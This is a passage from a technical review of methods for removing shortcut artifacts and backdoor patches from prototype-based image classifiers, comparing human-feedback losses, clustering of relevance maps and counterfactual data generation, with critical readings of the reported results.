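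An experimenter could run the same kind of refit on the CH-100 model by deleting prototypes 6 and 8, then refitting the last layer on a training set that includes bare stop signs. If accuracy on bare signs rose far above 38.2%, the remaining prototypes would already encode enough of the sign, and the marked training images would be the cause of the rebound. If accuracy hardly changed, the model would need new prototypes, which no change to the last layer can supply.

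## Retraining with human feedback on prototypes

Retraining the prototypes can produce new ones, which retraining only the last layer cannot do. But if every stop sign in the training set still carries a yellow square, the losses will again reward prototypes that match the square, so a person has to specify what the model should avoid. Researchers have tried two main forms of feedback, masks that mark irrelevant pixels in single images and judgments about whole prototypes.

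### Masks on single images

The earliest approach used masks to address an artifact problem in medicine. In *IAIA-BL*, Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) trained a ProtoPNet on mammograms to classify breast lesions by whether their edges were clearly defined, fuzzy or spiky. The model scored well on validation images but relied on parts of the image unrelated to the lesion's edge.

A radiologist then marked the relevant part of the edge on 30 images. Barnett and colleagues turned each marking into a mask $m_i$, which is 0 at relevant pixels and 1 everywhere else, and added a term to ProtoPNet's loss:

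$$\text{Fine}=\sum_{i}\Big(\sum_{j:\,p_j\in P_{y_i}}\lVert m_i\odot H_{ij}\rVert+\sum_{j:\,p_j\notin P_{y_i}}\lVert G_{ij}\rVert\Big)$$

$G_{ij}$ is the grid of similarity values between prototype $j$ and image $i$, $H_{ij}$ is the same grid stretched to the size of the image, and $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The first inner sum is zero if the prototypes of the image's own class match only inside the marked area. The second penalises any match with a prototype of another class. On images without detailed markings, the loss penalised matches outside a rectangle around the lesion.

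The finished model classified 83% of 78 test images correctly, with a 95% confidence interval from 75% to 92%. Barnett and colleagues saw no loss of accuracy compared with an ordinary network trained on the same data.

The explanations were judged by *activation precision*, the share of the brightest 5% of a heatmap that lies on the relevant region. This measure has the same weakness as the loss, because both depend only on where the heatmap is bright. A grid cell inside the marked area can carry information from outside that area, so a prototype could satisfy the loss and still depend on an artifact elsewhere in the image.

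### Verdicts on whole prototypes

A mask applies to one image, so an annotator may have to draw many. Bontempelli and colleagues designed their method, ProtoPDebug, to need less work, and presented it at ICLR in 2023.

For each prototype, the software displays the training images that match it best, with heatmaps. If a person decides that a match depends on an artifact, the software cuts out the highlighted area, passes the cut-out through the network, and stores the resulting vector as a forbidden concept. The person can forbid the concept for one class or for all of them, and can also store good matches as valid concepts. The model then trains with two additional losses, and the person inspects the new prototypes. These steps repeat until the person finds no more artifacts.

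Let $F_y$ be the forbidden concepts for class $y$, $V_y$ the valid ones, $v$ the number of classes, and $s(p,f)$ the usual similarity value between a prototype and a stored vector. The two losses are

$$\ell_{\text{for}}=\frac1v\sum_{y}\;\max_{p\in P_y,\;f\in F_y}s(p,f),\qquad
\ell_{\text{rem}}=-\frac1v\sum_{y}\;\min_{p\in P_y,\;u\in V_y}s(p,u),$$

and training minimises ProtoPNet's own loss plus $\lambda_{\text{f}}\,\ell_{\text{for}}+\lambda_{\text{r}}\,\ell_{\text{rem}}$.

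The *forgetting loss* penalises the strongest match between each class's prototypes and a forbidden concept. The *remembering loss* rewards the model for strengthening the weakest match between a class's prototypes and its valid concepts. Read literally, the second formula pulls every prototype of a class towards every valid concept, so it should work best when the valid concepts resemble each other.

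The forgetting loss is large at the settings Bontempelli and colleagues used for birds, where $\lambda_{\text{f}}$ is 100 and $\varepsilon$ is $10^{-8}$. With five classes, a prototype identical to a forbidden concept adds $100\times18.4/5=368$ to the loss. At a squared distance of 1 it still adds about 14, while the cross-entropy loss of a model that gives all five classes equal probability is 1.6. A prototype therefore has to move well away from a forbidden concept before the penalty becomes negligible.

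### Coloured squares on three bird species

Bontempelli and colleagues tested the losses on a planted artifact. They took five bird species and put a coloured square at a random position on every training image of three of them: the black-footed albatross, the Laysan albatross and the crested auklet. The square was a different colour for each of the three species. None of the 132 test images had a square.

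ProtoPDebug received one cut-out of each square. The comparison models were a ProtoPNet without feedback, a ProtoPNet trained on the same photographs without squares, and several versions of IAIA-BL. One version of IAIA-BL had three masks, which is the same amount of feedback as ProtoPDebug received. The others had masks on 5%, 20% or 100% of the training images.

All the models reached nearly perfect F1 scores on the training images within 15 epochs. Bontempelli and colleagues plot the test scores without printing the values, but they describe the order:

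| Model | F1 on test images without squares |
|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, trained without squares | Highest, the target for the repairs |
| ProtoPDebug, three cut-outs | Matched the target |
| IAIA-BL, masks on 100% of images | Better than no feedback, but below the target |
| IAIA-BL, masks on fewer images | Improved as the number of masks grew |
| IAIA-BL, three masks | No better than ProtoPNet without feedback |
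| ProtoPNet, trained with squares | Far below the target |

This is a much better result than Gautam and colleagues got by deleting prototypes from the CH-100 model, whose training data also had the artifact on every image of the affected class.

Bontempelli and colleagues also examined why deleting prototypes would fail here. Their ProtoPNet had two prototypes per class, and in one affected class both had learned the square. When they added a loss meant to keep the two prototypes apart, one still responded to the square and the other to something irrelevant, so deleting the first would have left nothing useful.

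The comparison with IAIA-BL is less conclusive. Bontempelli and colleagues tried four weights for the IAIA-BL loss and chose the one with the best F1 score on the test set, which should favour IAIA-BL. But the best weight, 0.001, was the smallest they tried, so a smaller one might have worked better. Other weights gave inconsistent results.

Because the test images contained no squares, the F1 scores show that the repaired model can recognise these birds without a square, but not whether it ignores one when present. The CH-50 model also did well on unmarked images while still responding to the square. Measuring any remaining response would require adding the auklet's square to images of albatrosses and counting how often the model classifies them as auklets.

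Three features of the set-up made the repair easier than it would be in practice. ProtoPDebug was given the cut-outs from the start of training, so the experiment tested prevention and did not require anyone to find the squares. Bontempelli and colleagues also froze the pretrained backbone, whereas the backbone of the stop-sign models was trained on the marked signs and could learn to spread information about the square. They also switched off projection, because it pulled prototypes towards the artifacts and put the ordinary ProtoPNet at a disadvantage, so the prototypes in these tests were not exact copies of training patches.

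Even so, ProtoPDebug occasionally learned another shortcut, the water in the background, which was not on the forbidden list.

### Lay judges and natural backgrounds

In a second experiment, Bontempelli and colleagues used the full loop on natural artifacts. To find bird species that ProtoPNet recognised partly by their surroundings, they made test images with each bird on another species' background, and compared a model trained on whole photographs with one trained on birds alone. They kept the 20 species with the largest difference in F1, trained a model on those, and gave feedback on the five worst.

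The judges were English-speaking laypeople recruited online, with a new group of ten in each round. They saw a photograph with a highlighted patch and decided whether the patch covered part of the bird or only background. If at least 80% chose background, the patch counted as an artifact. Judges took six seconds per image on average, and their agreement was 96%.

| Round | Patches judged background | Patches judged bird | No 80% agreement | Total |
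|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 73 | 5 | 97 |
| 2 | 6 | 63 | 5 | 74 |
| 3 | 3 | 73 | 2 | 78 |

In the first round, the prototypes of two species responded to branches and those of a third to the sky. Most of these did not return after the judges rejected them, but a prototype for the black-footed albatross now responded to the sea. The judges rejected that too, and accepted every prototype in the third round. Three background patches remained because acceptance depended only on a prototype's best-matching image.

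The new artifact is expected because forbidding branches or sky penalizes only one clue, and the training images still contain others that go with the species. In the first version of the paper, from May 2022, Bontempelli and colleagues reported that a chain replaced tree branches. A person has to keep inspecting the model until no misleading clues are left or the bird becomes easier to use than they are.

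The next table gives the scores for the five species. Activation precision here is the brightness-weighted share of the brightest heatmap values that lies on the bird. It is averaged over each species' two prototypes.

| Species | F1 before | F1 after | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-footed albatross | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Yellow-bellied flycatcher | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
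| Green violetear | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Seaside sparrow | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Cliff swallow | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

Mean F1 rose from 0.56 to 0.69, and two of the five species account for about four fifths of the gain. Bontempelli and colleagues report that mean activation precision rose from 0.68 to 0.90, but 0.68 is the average for only the first prototype of each species. The average over all ten prototypes was 0.72 before the repair.

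Precision and F1 don't always improve together. For the seaside sparrow, precision rose by 0.16 as the heatmaps moved onto the bird, but F1 rose by only 0.01, so the model barely improved at recognising it.

The F1 scores are better evidence here than in the test with squares, because an unfamiliar background can cause errors in a model that still relies on backgrounds. The size of the gain is less certain, because Bontempelli and colleagues chose species on which ProtoPNet did badly, and scores for such species may rise somewhat in any new training run. They don't report a model trained for the same number of rounds without feedback. Their first version, which had no lay judges, gave a final mean F1 of 0.62 instead of 0.69, so the result seems to vary with the feedback or the training run.

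### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

The third experiment involved detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays, a task on which earlier researchers had found strong artifacts. Bontempelli and colleagues trained on 7,390 negative and 250 positive images, and tested on 1,147 negative and 597 positive images from other collections. They supplied the feedback themselves, forbidding only obvious artifacts such as arms, elbows and areas outside the body.

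F1 rose from 0.26 to 0.54 after three corrections. Without the remembering loss in the last two training rounds, the final F1 was only 0.40.

The improvement looks less impressive next to trivial strategies. Bontempelli and colleagues don't specify which kind of F1 they used here. If it is the average of the scores for the two classes, as they describe for the coloured squares, a model that labels every test image positive would score 0.26, the same as the original ProtoPNet, which did predict COVID-19 too often. Tossing a coin would score about 0.49. If the score covers only the positive class, labelling everything positive would give 0.51. On either reading, the repaired model did only slightly better than a strategy that ignores the image, so it still couldn't detect the disease reliably after the obvious artifacts were removed.

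### Artifacts that the judges cannot see

An artifact can affect ProtoPNet's output only through a prototype, but ProtoPDebug relies on a person to recognise that prototype from its heatmaps and matching images. Other experiments suggest that people can fail to do this.

For most of the CH-50 prototypes where PRP put relevance on the square, the model's heatmaps did not highlight it. The heatmaps of Hoffmann and colleagues' models did not reveal the image compression either. A judge relying on these heatmaps would have approved the prototypes, so ProtoPDebug would have had nothing to forbid.

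The judges' 96% agreement shows that they read the pictures in the same way, but the objection still stands because a misplaced heatmap would mislead all ten equally. They were also asked only about bird and background, so neither their answers nor activation precision could reveal an artifact on the bird itself.

The forgetting loss may also miss prototypes that contain only a trace of an artifact, because it compares them with the vector for the cut-out alone. A cell over a stop sign's lettering can hold some information about a nearby square and still lie far from that vector. Such traces can add up, as they apparently did in CH-100.

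Bontempelli and colleagues acknowledge that debugging becomes difficult if people can't understand the prototypes. They argue that projection already addresses this, although they switched it off in their experiments. Even if they had used it, projection would only tie a prototype to a real patch, without showing which feature of the patch matters.

After each round, the experimenter could compare similarity scores with and without the artifact instead of relying on the heatmaps. When the artifact is a sea or sky background, the experimenter could swap backgrounds, as Bontempelli and colleagues did to choose the species.

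### Learning from ratings

Later methods use other kinds of feedback. In *Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining*, Li, Netzorg and colleagues (2024) asked online workers to rate heatmaps from 1 to 5. Workers based their ratings mainly on how much of the highlighted area lay on the bird, and could adjust them by a point according to how characteristic the highlighted body part was. Six workers rated each of 700 image-prototype pairs.

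Li and colleagues used 500 of the averaged ratings to train a *reward model*, a second network that predicts which of two heatmaps people would prefer. It was correct on 90.1% of held-out comparisons. Their method, R3, uses the reward model's predictions $r$ in three steps.

The first step moves each low-rated prototype $p_j$ towards patches with good ratings by maximising

$$\sum_{i}\frac{r(x_i,p_j)}{\lambda\lVert z_i^*-p_j\rVert^2+1},$$

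where the sum covers training images $x_i$ of the prototype's class, $z_i^*$ is the closest patch in each image and $\lambda$ is 100. This can improve a prototype that already covers part of a bird. It does little for one that matches only background, because its closest patches are background too. The second step therefore replaces the worst prototypes with randomly chosen patches that the reward model rates highly. The third step retrains the whole model with ProtoPNet's ordinary loss.

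With ResNet-34, accuracy on birds fell from 78.7% to 58.1% after the first two steps and rose to 80.2% after the third. Activation precision rose from 85.6% to 92.2%. Accuracy improved with four of the five backbones and fell by 0.3 points with the other. Li and colleagues conclude that accuracy and interpretability conflict only until the method has removed the shortcuts.

Their measurements do not fully support that conclusion. They tested accuracy only on ordinary photographs, without planted artifacts or unusual backgrounds. The other two measures, predicted rating and activation precision, both depend on heatmaps, and the method trains the prototypes to get better predicted ratings. The final step also has no penalty for relearning an artifact, so a strong one like the square in CH-100 could return.

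Li and colleagues also point out that people may reject a prototype because of a feature that looks odd but is useful, such as texture or contrast. This problem applies to all human feedback of this kind.

### Splitting a mixed prototype

A prototype that combines a square with lettering is hard to judge as simply good or bad. The method in *Personalized Interpretability* lets a user split a PIP-Net prototype in two. The software copies the prototype and its last-layer weights, and the user sorts the prototype's patches into two concepts. Training first adjusts only the two prototypes so that each responds to one concept, then refits their last-layer weights.

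Users rated between 80% and 88% of the split prototypes as more consistent than before. In a separate test on birds, software chose and split ten prototypes. The average share of patches showing a prototype's most common body part rose from 0.84 to 0.90, and accuracy stayed at 84.3%. On computer-generated birds, accuracy fell as the number of splits increased.

None of these tests involved removing an artifact. In principle, a user could separate the square from the lettering and delete only the square, but because the backbone stays frozen, this can work only if the backbone already represents the two differently. If each lettering vector also contains some information about the square, both halves of the split could contain it too.

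### Reweighting the training images

ProtoPDebug has done less well in other researchers' tests. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* compares it with Proto-RSet by removing up to 100 randomly chosen prototypes from ProtoPNets for birds, cars and dogs. ProtoPDebug's accuracy fell as more prototypes were removed, while Proto-RSet's did not. However, most randomly chosen prototypes are useful, and forbidding everything that resembles them should do more harm than deleting them. The comparison therefore measures the side effects of feedback more than its success against artifacts.

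In a more relevant test, Enouen and Galhotra applied ProtoPDebug to PIP-Net, using six computer science students' judgments of prototypes. The prototypes were for waterbirds and landbirds, and for cats and dogs photographed indoors or outdoors (MetaShift). Enouen and Galhotra compared ProtoPDebug with their own method, CBDebug, which uses judgments of prototypes to weight the training images.

CBDebug first records how strongly each image matches the rejected prototypes. It then shuffles the class labels to make a second data set in which those matches have no link to the class. A small classifier estimates the probability $\eta$ that an image's combination of matches and label comes from the shuffled set, and the image gets the weight

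$$u=\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

A waterbird on land is more typical of the shuffled set than of the real one, so it gets a large weight. The next table gives the average weights for one user's verdicts on Waterbirds. The last column contains the weights, calculated from the number of images in each group, that would completely remove the link between bird and background.

| Training images | Number | Average weight | Weight that removes the link |
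|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 7.1 | 14.7 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Reweighting raises the effective share of waterbirds on land from 5% to nearly 40%; the share would be 74% if bird and background were unrelated. CBDebug reduces the remaining link between them by pasting patches of the rejected concepts into low-weight images. A waterbird on water might receive patches of bamboo and keep its label. CBDebug then retrains the model on the altered and reweighted images.

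| Method, applied to PIP-Net | Worst group, Waterbirds | Worst group, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9% | 52.4% |
| ProtoPDebug | 71.6% | 52.4% |
| CBDebug, reweighting only | 74.2% | 56.1% |
| CBDebug, pasting only | 75.5% | 55.6% |
| CBDebug, both | 79.4% | 57.3% |

ProtoPDebug did not help the worst group on either data set. One likely reason is that backgrounds vary much more than a planted square. Cut-outs of a green square all look alike, but a patch of lake may not resemble a patch of sea or harbour, so the forgetting loss can penalise one kind of background while training still encourages the model to use the others. Part of the failure may also come from applying the loss to PIP-Net, which differs from the ProtoPNet for which Bontempelli and colleagues designed it.

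CBDebug's gains are larger but uncertain, with standard deviations of 4.3 and 3.1 points. On MetaShift, the worst group remained 25 points below the average accuracy of 82.3%. Learning from Failure, which uses no human feedback, reached 75.4% on Waterbirds and 56.0% on MetaShift. The students' verdicts therefore added about four points over that method on Waterbirds and about one on MetaShift.

Reweighting also needs exceptions in the training data. CBDebug can give more weight to the few waterbirds on land, but every stop sign in CH-100 has the square. The pasting step could make the square a less reliable clue by adding it to other signs, but someone would still have to remove it from some of the stop signs.

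## Cleaning the training images

Gautam and colleagues propose repairing the training data instead of the model, by removing the images that contain the artifact and training a new ProtoPNet on the rest. A person could find yellow squares among 1,392 stop signs by eye, but with a larger collection or a less obvious artifact, a computer has to sort the images. Their method sorts the images by what the trained model responds to in each one.

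### One map per image

It builds on Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced for ordinary classifiers. SpRAy makes one LRP map for each image of a class, shrinks the maps and groups similar ones. Images that the model recognises for the same reason should end up together.

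The grouping step is called spectral clustering. It links every pair of images with a strength that depends on how similar their maps $h_i$ and $h_j$ are, for example

$$s_{ij}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ sets how close two maps must be to count as similar. It then looks for sets of images with strong links inside and weak links between them. To do this, it puts the strengths in a matrix $S$ and their row sums in a diagonal matrix $D$, and calculates the eigenvalues of $I-D^{-1}S$. If the images fall into $k$ completely separate sets, exactly $k$ eigenvalues are zero, and their eigenvectors show which image belongs to which set. Real sets are never completely separate, so the analyst looks for a few small eigenvalues followed by a jump, and takes the number before the jump as the number of groups.

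Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to the horse photographs with the watermark, using an older type of classifier that is not a neural network. SpRAy found four groups. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and similar scenery. In the other two, it relied on the watermark, one in upright photographs and one in wide ones. When they pasted the watermark onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier changed its label from "car" to "horse".

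SpRAy also revealed that a neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding at the edges of the image, which was mostly plain blue in aeroplane photographs. Nobody had suspected this artifact, even after the researchers inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand.

SpRAy can miss artifacts too. Anders and colleagues trained ten networks on handwritten digits, colouring 20% of the images of a different digit for each network. The network trained with coloured 8s often classified other digits as 8 when they had the same colour, but SpRAy did not detect the problem.

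### Ten maps per image

ProtoPNet has ten stop prototypes, so PRP can produce ten maps of each stop sign. Gautam and colleagues treat these as ten views of the same image. They shrink each map to 80 by 80 pixels and use *multi-view clustering* to split the images into two groups, one of which should contain the marked images.

The simplest way to combine the maps is to join them into one long vector and run SpRAy on that. But the squared distance between two such vectors is the sum of the squared distances for the ten separate maps, so maps that vary for irrelevant reasons can outweigh those that show the square. In CH-50, for example, two of the ten prototypes respond strongly even to random noise.

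Multi-view methods search for a grouping that fits all the views. *Co-Reg* runs spectral clustering on each view, with an added term that favors solutions where the views agree on which images are similar. *CoMVC* trains a small neural network for each view, combines the networks' outputs using learned weights, and assigns each image to a group. An extra loss penalizes differences between the outputs for different views of the same image.

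Because CoMVC's results vary between runs, Gautam and colleagues trained it 20 times and kept the run with the lowest loss, which they could calculate without knowing which images are marked. They repeated this whole procedure five times. The table gives the share of images that each method put in the correct group, with the standard deviation. The F1 score for finding marked images is in brackets.

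| Training set | SpRAy, one LRP map | SpRAy, ten PRP maps joined | CoMVC | Co-Reg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CH-50 | 54.06% ± 1.62 (0.68) | 53.52% ± 0.75 (0.68) | 99.99% ± 0.00 (0.99) | 99.57% ± 0.00 (0.99) |
| CH-20 | 75.92% ± 1.11 (0.08) | 81.98% ± 1.55 (0.28) | 82.27% ± 20.52 (0.75) | 94.54% ± 0.00 (0.86) |
| BD-15 | 83.18% ± 5.76 (0.21) | 85.72% ± 3.87 (0.30) | 66.85% ± 6.91 (0.76) | 99.42% ± 0.00 (0.98) |

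Co-Reg is the only method that works well on all three sets. Its accuracy corresponds to six mistakes among 1,392 images in CH-50 and to 76 mistakes in CH-20. The F1 score for CH-20 implies that between 35 and 54 of the roughly 278 marked images ended up in the group to keep, so 3% to 5% of the images in the cleaned stop class would still have the square. That may be enough for the model to learn the square again, since Yang and colleagues' networks responded to a whole-image pattern after only one to three marked images.

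CoMVC was almost perfect on CH-50, where the two groups are the same size, but unreliable on CH-20, where its mean was 82% with a standard deviation of 20.5 points. Three results near 97% and two near 60% would give roughly those figures. Choosing the run with the lowest loss evidently doesn't guarantee a good split.

### Scores that look better than they are

SpRAy's F1 of 0.68 on CH-50 looks like partial success, but it is close to what a method would score without looking at the images. CH-50 has 696 marked stop signs and 696 bare ones. A method that calls every image marked finds all 696 marked images and raises 696 false alarms, so

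$$F_1=\frac{2\times696}{2\times696+696+0}=0.67.$$

In the 2021 preprint, Gautam and colleagues give the full counts for SpRAy's best result with a single prototype's maps. SpRAy put all 696 marked images and 643 bare ones in one group, and the remaining 53 bare images in the other. The F1 score was 0.68, but removing the first group would leave only 53 stop signs to train on.

Accuracy is misleading in CH-20 because only a fifth of the stop signs are marked. Labeling every image as unmarked gives 80% accuracy and an F1 of zero. SpRAy's accuracy was only two points higher than this baseline with ten joined maps, and it was below the baseline with one map. Reporting the share of marked images removed and the share of unmarked images kept would be clearer.

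CoMVC's two scores on BD-15 don't fit together. If a share $e$ of the images is in the wrong group, the correctly identified marked images make up a share

$$\frac{F_1\,e}{2(1-F_1)}$$

of the total. Co-Reg's scores on BD-15 imply that between 11% and 20% of the images labelled "speed limit" are marked stop signs. CoMVC's scores would require at least 52%. Its F1 of 0.76 may describe the unmarked group by mistake. Whatever the explanation, an accuracy of 66.85% is worse than calling every image unmarked.

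### Preprint and journal results

The preprint's results came from single runs, chosen by lowest loss for CoMVC, and some looked much better than the journal's averages.

| Method and training set | Preprint | Journal |
|---|---|---|
| CoMVC, CH-20 | 97.27% (0.92) | 82.27% (0.75) |
| CoMVC, BD-15 | 78.57% (0.57) | 66.85% (0.76) |
| SpRAy with one LRP map, BD-15 | 97.61% (0.91) | 83.18% (0.21) |

Co-Reg's results are the same in both versions, but parts of the journal's text still use the preprint's results. In the text, SiMVC, a simpler version of CoMVC, is the best method on CH-20 with 97.99%, although the journal's table leaves it out. The text also includes an explanation for SpRAy's high F1 of 0.91 on the backdoor, but the new average is 0.21 with a standard deviation of 0.24. The table is the better source because it shows how much the results vary.

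### What the method needs to know

Gautam and colleagues knew which class to search and how many groups to look for. A user without that knowledge would have to search every class, and splitting a class in two always produces two groups, even when the class has no artifact. In an unmarked stop class, the split might separate "stop" signs from "stop ahead" signs. Two groups can also be too few, as with the horse photographs, where SpRAy put the watermarked images in two of its four groups. Gautam and colleagues tested the clustering only on traffic signs with a single artifact.

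A person also has to decide which group to remove. This is easy when the artifact is a yellow square, but the most distinctive group is not always the suspicious one. When Anders and colleagues sorted photographs of swimming trunks into 32 groups, the two most distinctive groups showed ordinary swimming trunks. The third most distinctive group showed men's upper bodies, which they considered a Clever Hans artifact.

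It is also unclear how much the PRP maps contribute. Gautam and colleagues compared several ways of clustering the maps, but did not cluster the photographs or the backbone's vectors. A bright square in a fixed place might be easy to find without maps, and a backdoor may be easier still. Anders and colleagues made a Clever Hans training set by putting a small grey patch on 25% of the aeroplanes. They made a backdoor set by putting the patch on 10% of the images and relabelling those as aeroplanes. They then scored each image labelled "aeroplane" by how unusual the network's internal values were. This score separated the backdoor images perfectly, but was hardly better than guessing for the Clever Hans images. Co-Reg's success on CH-50 and CH-20 is therefore better evidence that the maps help than its success on BD-15.

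### The missing retraining result

Neither version of the paper reports the accuracy of a ProtoPNet retrained on the cleaned images. The experiments show that clustering can find most of the marked images, but not that removing them stops the model from responding to the square. Testing this would require retraining on each cleaned set and measuring accuracy on images with and without the square, including signs of other classes. A useful comparison would be a model retrained after removing the same number of images at random.

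Anders and colleagues call removing the affected images and retraining a "most naive approach", because it also discards any useful features those images contain. In CH-50, it would remove half the stop signs. The remaining 696 bare signs might well be enough, since the original model already recognised most bare signs, but a dataset for a rare disease might have far fewer images to spare.

Removing the marked images is more attractive for a backdoor. Those in BD-15 have the wrong label, so the speed-limit class loses nothing useful without them. Correcting their labels would keep the images, but 15% of the stop signs would then have a square, which would turn the backdoor into a Clever Hans artifact.

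In CH-100, removing the marked images would remove the whole stop class.

### Adding images instead

The alternative is to add images that make the artifact a less reliable clue. Anders and colleagues do this by adding the artifact to images from other classes and continuing training. In CH-100, this would still leave the training set without any bare stop signs. Someone also has to find the artifact first and be able to copy it.

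*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) presents Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), which doesn't require anyone to identify the artifact beforehand. CFKD uses an image generator to alter a training image slightly so that the classifier changes its answer. A "teacher", who can be a person, then judges whether the altered image belongs to the new class. If it doesn't, the classifier has responded to something irrelevant, and the software adds the altered image to the training set with the original label. The classifier then trains on the enlarged set.

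One classifier had to recognise smiling faces, but a copyright tag was usually more opaque on the smiling ones. To switch the answer from "not smiling" to "smiling", the generator sometimes made the tag more opaque without changing the mouth. A teacher would see that the person still wasn't smiling, so the altered picture would become a counterexample. An advantage over feedback on prototypes is that the teacher judges an ordinary picture and doesn't have to interpret a heatmap.

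The next table compares CFKD with two other repairs. DFR refits the last layer on equal numbers of images from each combination of class and misleading feature. RR-ClArC retrains the model with a penalty for responding to that feature. Each score is the average accuracy over the four combinations.

| Task | Misleading feature | Original | DFR | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Background brightness | 51.1% | 52.1% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
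| Smiling | Copyright tag | 51.3% | 53.0% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair | Gender | 72.7% | 77.5% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue images | Hospital | 55.3% | 71.9% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Growth stage of ovarian follicles | Follicle size | 65.9% | 73.3% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

CFKD did best on four of the five tasks, even though DFR and RR-ClArC received correct labels for the misleading feature. But CFKD's teacher in these tests was a second network trained on data without the misleading link, which a user would rarely have. Bender and colleagues tried a human teacher only on the simple squares, where it also improved the classifier. A teacher that answered at random reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance, so the benefit came from the teacher's judgments and not merely from having more images.

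A later comparison, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tests nine versions of the same tasks. CFKD had the best average in six. On one version of the tissue images, CFKD didn't improve the average, and accuracy on the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. On the follicles, DFR reached 82.7% instead of the earlier 73.3%, which reduces CFKD's lead to about one point on a test set of roughly 150 images. The two researchers who wrote this study also worked on CFKD, so it is not an independent check.

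The same study used SpRAy to label the misleading feature automatically. The labels were good enough to use in only five of the nine versions, and some of those five required extensive tuning. The authors doubt that someone who didn't already know the misleading feature could have got the same results. The test was harder than CH-20 because the rarest combination had only eight training images in most versions.

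CFKD could in principle repair a model like CH-100, because it can create the images the training set lacks, which are stop signs without the square. When the generator is used to turn a marked stop sign into a speed-limit sign, it might only erase the square. A person would label the result a stop sign, and CFKD would add it to the training set with that label. Bender and colleagues found that CFKD worked on the squares and smiling faces even when every training image fit the misleading link.

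However, they tested it only on ordinary classifiers with two classes. With five groups of road sign, the generator would have to try several target classes for each image. It would also have to draw a convincing bare stop sign, though its training images contain none. A ProtoPNet would probably need new prototypes too, so refitting its last layer on the added images, as the later study did with ordinary networks, might not be enough.
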